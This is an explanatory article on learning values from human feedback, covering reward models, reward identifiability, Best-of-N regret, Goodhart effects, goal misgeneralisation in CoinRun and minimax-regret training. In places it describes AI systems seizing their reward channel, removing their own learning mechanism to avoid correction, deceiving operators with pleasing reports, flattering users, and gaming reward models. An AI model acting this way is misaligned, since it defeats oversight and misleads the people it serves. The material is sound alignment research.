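# Value learning from feedback, and how a system can recognise that its feedback is insufficient for a decision

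## Learning values from feedback, and the cases feedback does not cover

Value learning is the attempt to have a computer system infer what people want from evidence, instead of having programmers specify it. The evidence may consist of rewards, labels, comparisons between two results, or demonstrations of how a person does a task. Feedback is any signal from people about how good an outcome or action is. Engineers rely on it when nobody can state the goal exactly. For example, most people can recognise a good summary of an article, but almost nobody could write out the rule they use to judge it.

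People give feedback on particular situations, and a system in use will eventually meet others. In a new situation, several goals may fit all the past feedback equally well but lead to different actions. The system then needs a way to recognise that its evidence is insufficient to choose between them, preferably before it takes an irreversible action.

### Rewards, policies and reward models

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the terms with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule by which the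 agent chooses an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". At first the policy is mostly random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the agent comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Formally, the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

A reward function is a rule that assigns each state or outcome a number for how good it is. The thermostat's reward function fits on one line, but no such line exists for "a helpful answer", so developers of language models train a neural network, called a reward model, on feedback to predict the reward a person would give. The feedback is usually a set of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user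 asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second answer.

To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

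P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is one half, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 percent for the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning, treating the prompt as the state, the whole answer as the action and the reward model's score as the reward. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting version. Lambert traces the method from experiments on Atari games in 2017 to ChatGPT, and says it is now one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

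In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious. The label does not record why it was preferred. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator used to judge it, on the distribution from which the responses came.

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training data came; anything unlike those situations is out-of-distribution. Training a policy with a reward model moves the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data. Annotators compare answers from an earlier model, and reinforcement learning then favours the answers the reward model scores highest, which may resemble nothing the annotators saw. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting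 error. The bound depends partly on how well the reward model fits its training data and partly on how far the policy's outputs have moved from that data. More labels on the earlier model's answers help with the fit, but reducing the distance takes labels on answers closer to those the new policy produces.

Good results on familiar data can hide the gap altogether. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models that learn preferences from weak labels could appear successful on data like their training data and then fail to transfer to other preference datasets.

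### Soares's proposal and the animatronics

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers value learning in much more capable machines. It starts from image recognition. Writing a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video is close to impossible, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Soares proposed teaching values the same way. An inductive value learner would classify outcomes instead of pictures. It would build a causal model of the world, use it to predict the outcome of each available action, rate those outcomes and take the action with the best one. Labelled examples of good and bad outcomes would adjust the ratings.

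A 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard shows how specifying a goal directly, rather than learning values from feedback, can go wrong. He suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a machine to maximise this recognised happiness. Soares objected that the best way to do so would be to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. Hibbard had by then acknowledged the flaw. In nearly all human experience, the human-shaped things that look happy are about two metres tall and have moral worth, so nobody thinks to mention either property. A goal that counts only happy-looking figures leaves both properties unconstrained, and the machine would get the highest count by making small figures with no moral worth.

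A system that learns from labelled data can also come to value animatronic figures. Suppose the designers collect real cases of happy human beings, which they rate highly, and real cases of pointless suffering, which they rate low. A simple rule that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable fits every example, but so does a rule that requires an actual person inside. The two rules give different results only for animatronics, and a designer could easily never include an animatronic figure labelled "worthless", because the point seems too obvious to teach. Soares called this the problem of unforeseen inductions. A data set that covers every relevant dimension its designers can think of may still miss one that matters. Testing offers limited protection, since designers who overlook a dimension when they collect the training data will probably overlook it again when they write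 the tests. He concluded that a safe learner would have to find plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no data, and ask its operators about them.

The example is dated in one respect, because a current language model asked whether a warehouse of smiling robots is as good as a happy town would very likely say no. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-4 is already pretty good at extracting preferences from human data. Soares had allowed for something like this, writing that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the data to work out that people care whether happy-looking figures have brains, and that the difficulty would be designing it to use that information correctly. Broad knowledge of people makes it easier to guess which gaps in the feedback are important, but the reward model is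 fitted to a much narrower set of comparisons and may still not fill those gaps the way a person would.

### Two uses of the term

Authors disagree on whether reinforcement learning counts as value learning. Soares set aside the plain version, in which a user controls the machine through a reward signal. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could seize control of the reward channel. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, illustrates the incentive with a sandwich-making robot that receives its reward from a human observer. If the robot is capable enough, its best move is to take the reward button and press it itself. Soares therefore wanted goals defined over outcomes in the world.

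Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that systems will have to learn inductively what people want, and gave reinforcement learning as an example of how. They listed tampering with sensors and other proxies, such as the reward channel, as a separate research problem, so the disagreement is mostly about how to classify that problem. The broader usage, which counts reinforcement learning as value learning, is more convenient here because missing evidence is a problem for either kind of learner. Soares's complaint still partly applies to reward models, since they learn from what annotators can observe. He imagined an operator whose friend must go into hiding. A machine that abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, reports that all is well and spends the savings on the operator may produce observations the operator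 likes better than those of an honest rescue.

Taylor and colleagues named the central problem inductive ambiguity identification, after an earlier MIRI agenda. An inductive ambiguity is a case in which the training data fit several generalisations that disagree about a new input. In a harmless example from the MIRI talk, a classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs cannot infer from those pictures that a wild cat is a cat. The agenda requires a system to recognise when it is "too inexperienced to make a critical decision safely", and to consult a person in those cases and no others.

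### The tank classifier

Both MIRI papers illustrate the problem with different versions of the same story. In Soares's version, researchers train a classifier to find tanks concealed in woods. They photograph the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one. The classifier does extremely well on pictures withheld from training but fails on new ones, because it has learned to detect brightness. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the US Army wants to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine, and the researchers discover the mistake by inspection after the results look suspiciously good.

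Both papers cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but their versions of the tank story differ from the article's. Jeff Kaufman quotes the passage in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The Dreyfuses describe woods with and without tanks, as Soares does, but with the weather reversed. They also call the story a "legend" and give no source. In a book also published in 1992, Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word but dropped the word "legend".

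The story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned to detect brightness is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects many versions of the story and finds no primary source for any of them. Nearly every detail varies between versions, from the decade to the type of photograph. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and by Kanal's account it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group's preparatory work included a processing step that removes absolute brightness. The story most likely began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled about half a century later that, after a talk on tank detection, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen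 thinks later tellers turned this suggestion into a finding.

The story still works as a thought experiment. Its most useful detail is that the withheld pictures came from the same two days as the training pictures, so a perfect score on them could not show whether the classifier had learned "tank" or "cloudy". Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects that its training pictures include no Soviet tanks under cloud and requests a label. They add that the Soviets may start disguising their tanks once they know about the classifier, in which case deploying it changes the data it will receive.

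The story is no evidence of how often such things occur, and Branwen argues that it exaggerates the danger. Standard image preparation now tends to remove differences in overall brightness, and the measured effects of biased data are often partial. In one comparison from 2011, a car classifier's score fell from 57 to 36 percent when researchers moved it from one image collection to another, a serious loss but well short of total failure.

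In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become obsequious. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Evaluations before the launch missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report, adds that the company had told testers to look at tone and style but had not explicitly told them to check for sycophancy. This closely fits Soares's description, since the tests left out a dimension that mattered. The user ratings, however, probably favoured the wrong behaviour rather than leaving the learner without evidence, so a system that checked only for gaps in its data would have had no reason to stop.

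### Critical decisions and the four steps

OpenAI was able to withdraw its update. A decision is critical when a wrong choice would do great harm and nothing done later could repair it. Both conditions are necessary. Shredding an old shopping list is irreversible but trivial, while sending a large payment to the wrong account is serious but a bank can often reverse it. The definition does not depend on whether the situation is familiar, since a strange situation may carry no risk and a routine one may be deadly.

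A system therefore needs a stricter standard than high average accuracy. Taylor and colleagues have in mind guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They judge that a method whose answers include the truth 95 percent of the time is insufficient, because a single error could be too much. In 1,000 critical decisions, such a method would miss the truth about 50 times. Asking a person about every decision would avoid these errors but defeat the purpose of having the system.

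Any workable method between those extremes must represent the alternatives, detect that they matter in the present case, decide whether to act, and learn from the answer if it asks.

To represent the alternatives, a system has to keep more than one explanation of the feedback. A classifier that keeps only its best-fitting rule, "dark picture, American tank", will apply it confidently to every dark picture. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Bayesian classifier, which spreads probability over many possible rules, could include a variable for how much light levels matter. It would then be uncertain about exactly those pictures whose label depends on the light. Including the right variables is hard. If nothing in the system corresponds to the difference between a person and an animatronic figure, careful use of probability will not make it uncertain about which one it is seeing.

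The system must then detect whether the alternatives matter in the case at hand. The brightness rule and the tank rule agree on a dark photograph of an American tank but disagree on a dark photograph of a Soviet one. In cases of disagreement, learners in some frameworks, such as KWIK ("knows what it knows"), output "I don't know". An agent should instead check whether the disagreement changes the best action. Two reward functions can assign quite different numbers to every outcome and still favour the same choice, in which case a question would waste someone's time. Soares worried about a learner that spends weeks asking about wind and elevation before it asks about brains.

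Whether a system should act or ask also depends on the stakes. If there is a 2 percent chance that an action is wrong, and the harm would be a thousand times the burden of asking a question, the expected harm is twenty times that burden and the system should ask. This applies only if a person is available and waiting is safe. A car approaching an obstacle at speed cannot wait for an answer, so it needs a fallback that is tolerable under every explanation of the feedback that has not been ruled out.

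When a person labels a single dark photograph "Soviet", the system should discard the brightness rule everywhere, not just for that photograph. The person's answer also has to be sound. Soares noted that any query will affect the operator in some way, so a system that models its operator could steer the reply. He also considered a machine that currently rates the animatronics highly. It may predict that more training data would lower the rating and that it would then produce fewer of them. If it can remove its own learning mechanism, it may rank that action highest. Soares wanted the initial system to rate such actions poorly, but in 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for building one that does.

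## Why the same feedback can fit several goals

Suppose a home-care robot learns from people's ratings of how well its patients are doing. It describes each outcome by two features between 0 and 1: how well the patient reports being, and how well the patient is. It predicts the rating as a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × (reports being well) + w₂ × (is well), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

During training every patient reports honestly, so the two features always agree. For a patient at 0.7 on both, any pair of weights that sums to 1 gives a predicted rating of 0.7. All such pairs therefore fit the ratings perfectly, and a learner that doesn't favour either feature may settle on (0.5, 0.5).

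Now the robot must choose between two actions that each give the two features different values. Action A persuades a patient to say she is fine and leaves her untreated, which gives features (1, 0). Action B treats her with partial success, but she keeps complaining, which gives (0, 0.4). The robot scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.2, and chooses A. If people care only about patients being well, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.4, so the robot chose wrongly. It would make the same mistake with any w₁ above 2/7.

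Feedback on a thousand more honest patients would not narrow down the weights, because it would fit the same pairs as before. A single dishonest patient could narrow them down, because if a person rates an outcome with features (1, 0) at zero, w₁ must be zero. Agents trained on the video game CoinRun faced the same kind of ambiguity, since the coin always lay at the end of the level.

Comparisons have the same weakness as ratings. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify a change in the weights only if it alters the difference in reward between two outcomes. Any two of the robot's training outcomes differ by equal amounts on both features, so moving weight from one feature to the other doesn't change any predicted comparison.

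### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Reward identifiability is how much of the true reward function a learner could recover from a given kind of feedback, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together all reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. A learner may end up with any reward function in the same group as the true one. The feedback is sufficient for a task if every function in that group gives the same result for the task.

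| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfect expert | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same best actions |
| The full policy of an expert who makes costly errors less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with errors more common when the two are close in value | Rewards for events that cannot happen in the training environment |
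| The same comparisons without errors | At least the scale of the rewards as well, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |

Potential shaping gives each state a number, which the agent gains on entering the state and loses on leaving it. If a robot gains five points on entering the kitchen and loses five on leaving, the visit adds nothing to its total. With discounting, the gains and losses still cancel over a whole run, except for a term that depends only on where the robot started. That term is the same for every policy, so their ranking does not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives a similar limit for a noisy expert whose reward depends on the state and action. The expert's behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a potential, whatever method the learner uses.

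The last two rows of the table show that people who sometimes make errors provide more information than people who never do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who picks the better result 88 percent of the time reveals that it leads by about two points, while someone who picks it every time reveals only the order. The order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A doctor who knows only that full recovery is better than partial recovery, and partial recovery better than none, can't tell whether to choose a treatment that gives full recovery half the time and none otherwise over one that always gives partial recovery.

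This advantage depends on people making errors at the rates the model assumes. How the model assumes people judge behaviour also affects the ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes earlier work in which goals could be identified better from feedback under a model where people judge behaviour by its regret than under one where they add up its rewards.

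Most of these ambiguities are harmless for finding an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the feedback, but they can cause problems when the environment changes. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, which can cause problems even in the original environment, for the reason the doctor's choice illustrates.

Suppose a robot leaves a room by a corridor that takes it to the hall half the time and to the garden the other half. The true reward is 1 for either place. A reward function that gives 11 for the hall and −9 for the garden has the same average, so an expert's demonstrations fit both reward functions. If someone then locks the door to the hall, the corridor always leads to the garden, which is worth 1 under the true reward function but −9 under the other.

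Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. For any two environments, some reward function is indistinguishable from the true one in the first environment but gives arbitrary values in the second to every action whose consequences have changed. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If it depends only on the current state and the action, the learner has no average to divide among possible next states, so this particular ambiguity disappears. Comparing short stretches of behaviour also avoids the ambiguity for events that can happen in training, but does not determine the value of events that become possible only later.

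Combining kinds of feedback can help if each one determines something about the reward that the others don't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer's reward as an average and a spread around it. No number of comparisons alone can identify both. Adding labels that record whether an answer clears each of two fixed quality thresholds makes this possible, and in a simulation this method recovered both quantities while models trained only on comparisons did not. Skalse and colleagues found, however, that most kinds of feedback leave similar things undetermined within a single environment, and they suggest collecting data from several environments.

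### How a small training error becomes a large loss

The care robot had no evidence about one of its features. But even a reward model with plenty of evidence can be almost exactly right on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Regret measures how much true reward a policy gives up compared with a better one.

Suppose a language model's ordinary answers are worth 0.5, and its reward model scores them correctly. One odd answer is worth 0, but the reward model scores it at 1. The language model gives this answer once in 10,000 times. The reward model's mean squared error is therefore 1/10,000 (a root-mean-square error of 0.01), and a test on a few hundred of the language model's answers would probably find no error.

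Developers then train the language model to score highly, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting version. Liu and colleagues solve this problem exactly by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. With τ at 0.05, the odd answer's half-point lead multiplies its odds by about 22,000. It then makes up 69 percent of all answers, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.16. With τ at 0.1, the odd answer makes up about 1.5 percent. The reward model is the same in both cases, so the developers cannot predict from its test score which result they will get.

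Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get. Their result concerns any method that draws answers from a starting model and uses a reward model to choose among them. There are cases in which its regret is at least

¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

The error is an average over the starting model's answers. The coverage coefficient, C, grows as the better policy's answers become rarer under the starting model. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the starting model gives it one time in 10,000, C is 10,000. With a typical error of 0.01, the formula then gives a regret of a quarter of a point, on a scale that may run only from 0 to 1, and more computation does not reduce it.

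The theorem applies when C is at least 16. It describes the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict what usually happens. Huang and colleagues also give a method whose regret matches this limit up to a constant factor. Low training error is therefore reassuring if the starting model already gives good answers fairly often and the method for choosing among answers is cautious enough.

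Best-of-N, a less cautious method, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. In the example above, a single draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the odd answer, but 10,000 draws have about a 63 percent chance of including it, and when included it always receives the highest score. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the regret of Best-of-N grows in proportion to √N, apart from minor factors. In one of their experiments, which used school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. The precise limits may depend on how one measures error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses the method under other measures of error and performance.

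Searching for high scores favours answers that the reward model overrates, so *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs gives inconsistent estimates for the updated policy, meaning the estimates may not approach the right values even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

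*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case much like the odd answer. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to produce apologies persistently, its scores rose, and training collapsed.

The usual pattern is an early improvement followed by a decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this pattern with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and substitute rewards. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The decline is not inevitable, and *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the law is not a theorem about every reward model. Developers can delay or reduce the decline with stronger penalties or more pessimistic scoring.

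A missing feature makes the search even more dangerous, as with Hibbard's happiness-maximising machine. Soares describes a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. A simulation containing only the features that the people who set the task thought relevant would have led to an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, the algorithm produced a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

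### Separating what people want from their mistakes

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how people's feedback relates to their values. But people make systematic mistakes, and the problem is harder when the learner does not know which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents their values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes every bias and weakness. The learner sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both from it.

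Any reward function at all can fit the policy, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann give some extreme examples:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person values each action exactly because it is the one they take, and plans perfectly.
- The person has the opposite of their true values, and a planner that reliably works against them.

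Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because these explanations can fit the person's behaviour there too. If the learner cannot rule out any reward function, any policy it follows has at least half the worst possible regret under at least one of them.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such description must contain enough information to produce the person's policy, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy. The first two explanations in the list add only a few instructions to that description, which puts them among the simplest available. A realistic explanation must specify much more. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's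 social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, so a realistic planner must include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of a realistic planner and reward function adds almost nothing to their length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge several weak points in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They answer that the steps in their argument are short in any reasonable language, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. Their claim that the realistic account is much longer than the simplest ones is a conjecture supported by arguments about human psychology, though the reversed-sign result does not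 depend on it.

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, which they could not do if the task were hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, and that a machine needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. They point to early work in which a learner starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational, then adjusts its planner to fit that person's systematic errors.

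Asking people what they want can supply evidence, but their answers are also behaviour, and a learner can use them only by assuming that people usually mean what they say. This modest assumption greatly reduces the argument's practical importance, but no number of observations can replace it. A similar problem arises when several annotators compare results. In the model used by *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the labels depend on an annotator's trustworthiness multiplied by the difference in reward. Reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged, so the designer has to assume that at least some annotators are trying to choose the better result.

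The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people's errors are random and more common in close cases. Labels can reveal some violations of this assumption, such as circular preferences, but not a bias that produces the same labels as a real preference. For example, if annotators regularly mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the reward model will reward confidence as if they wanted it.

### Four ways for feedback to be insufficient

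The simplest problem is too few examples, which more data of the same kind can fix. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that when the reward function is a weighted sum of known features, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This holds only for the differences that the comparisons cover.

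The same paper gives an example of what happens otherwise. Four actions have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first two actions many times, but compare the second with the third only once. There is about a 27 percent chance that this single comparison favours the worse action. When it does, the learner tends to overrate a feature that the first two actions share, and picks one of them instead of the fourth, whose true reward is at least 1 higher. The learner's expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however many times people compare the first two. Ten more comparisons of the second action with the third would help more than another thousand of the first with the second.

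When a dimension is missing, the data never vary in a way that separates the possible goals. The care robot's data from honest patients are an example, and data from more honest patients would not help. New data can help if they include cases in which the features differ, or a different kind of feedback that provides the information missing from the first.

In other cases, none of the hypotheses the system can consider is correct. Suppose the care robot has a simpler design, with a single weight on what patients report. All the patients in its training data say they are well, but only half of them are. Those who are well get a rating of 1, and the rest get 0. The ratings distinguish the two groups, but the robot cannot represent the difference. The best fit by squared error is a weight of 0.5, and more data of this kind only make the robot more certain of it. More data can help the designers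 notice the poor fit, but fixing it requires a better set of hypotheses.

An adequate set of hypotheses can also become inadequate when the system's model of the world changes. Soares imagines a system that learns the goal of making diamond through labels based on carbon atoms. It later adopts a model of physics with protons, neutrons and electrons, in which "atom" is no longer a basic object. Unless it can identify nuclei with six protons as the carbon atoms it learned about, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

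Finally, people may not have settled what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. More data can help a learner measure such shifts precisely, but it does not determine which answer should count. The person may need time to think, or may never reach a stable view.

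Different people also want different things. If 60 percent of labels favour one answer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.4 points higher than the other, whether everyone mildly prefers it or 60 percent of people firmly want it and 40 percent firmly reject it. Asking the same people repeatedly and recording who gave each label can distinguish these cases. Designers must still decide, as Liu and colleagues note, whether the target should be the average preference, the preference of a particular group, a separate preference for each user, or a compromise designed to be acceptable to all.

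## Trained agents that pursued the wrong goal in new settings

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained agent can learn a wrong goal when several goals fit the same feedback. In the best-known demonstration, an agent plays the video game CoinRun. It starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin.

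The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could still reach, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level.

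This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In new situations, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment as its example.

### How often the agent missed the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment as a benchmark for their algorithm, ACE, and tested the ordinary agent on 50,000 new levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The difference of 3.63 points may come simply from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level the agent passed the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely. These rates are not comparable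 with those of the original experiment, which used a different scoring method.

In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before. Without such comparisons, a designer could easily mistake coins collected by accident for evidence that the agent had partly learned the intended goal.

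Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. An incapable agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse states. To make the distinction precise, they compare how probable a path through the environment is for a system pursuing a goal and for an arbitrary rule that maps observations to actions. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability above 99.9 percent that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7 percent for a path that broke down into random moves. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow.

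Even in CoinRun, the agent's learned goal is hard to identify exactly. It might have been heading for the end wall rather than to the right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The network also included a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, so the critic and the part of the network that chose actions had learned different wrong goals.

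Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped further.

### Cases with correct rewards

In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. Shah and colleagues emphasise this because it separates goal misgeneralisation from cases in which designers reward the wrong thing. One of their examples is an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between rounds. It was rewarded for each correct visit and penalised for each incorrect one, and it could observe its recent rewards.

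During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was also a failure but a much less harmful one.

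The agent could have used the penalties to work out that its companion was wrong. But following the companion had always been a good strategy in training, so the agent had never had to learn when to stop.

In another of their experiments, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it. Shields protect it from the monsters but earn no reward. The researchers trained one agent on rounds of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on rounds of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, switched to apples as intended.

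The training data in this experiment contained evidence against the wrong goal, because apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that overrated shields lost very few points during the short rounds, so training did little to correct it. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur even when the wrong goal fits the feedback slightly less well than the intended one.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

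*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this observation. Its setting has a collection of levels, a true goal, and a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour as the true one. For example, a mouse in a maze should find the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the top left corner" is a proxy goal.

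A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than a fixed amount C under the true goal. A share α of training levels are distinguishing, and after deployment the share rises to β. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels, but in practice it falls short of the maximum by a small amount, ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this mouse. After deployment, its average loss can exceed β × C.

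If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of training levels, for instance, the mouse loses at most 0.01 on average. If the cheese is outside the corner in every level after deployment, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 each time it goes to the corner, its average loss rises above 0.8. The theorem proves only that such a policy can pass training. Whether training produces it depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

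Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead, where regret is how far the policy's reward in a level falls short of the best achievable there. An adversary, a program that selects training levels, looks for those where the policy's regret is highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has its highest regret where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary selects those levels even if they were rare. In the theorem, the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and on average over any mixture of levels.

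Worst-case reward would not work as well as regret. If some mazes have no path to the cheese, every policy earns zero there, and an adversary that minimises reward could keep choosing those mazes even though the mouse would learn nothing from them. An adversary that maximises regret would not choose them, because their regret is zero.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent. In one world the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had keys that open chests, and agents were rewarded only for opening a chest. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest worlds until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish world 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply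 to every environment.

The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. In the corner world, all of them learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest combination paired ACCEL, a method that also makes small edits to stored levels, with a program that calculated the best achievable reward exactly. It was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

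Without that program, the methods had to estimate the best achievable reward from the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in the level. This failed badly in the chest world, where there were usually three keys and ten chests during training, but ten keys and three chests in the distinguishing levels. The agent rarely stumbled on a high reward where chests were scarce, so the estimates understated how much it was losing there, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Very rare levels were also a problem, because an adversary cannot repeat a level it has never found. ACCEL could overcome even a complete absence of distinguishing levels, but only when its edits could create them.

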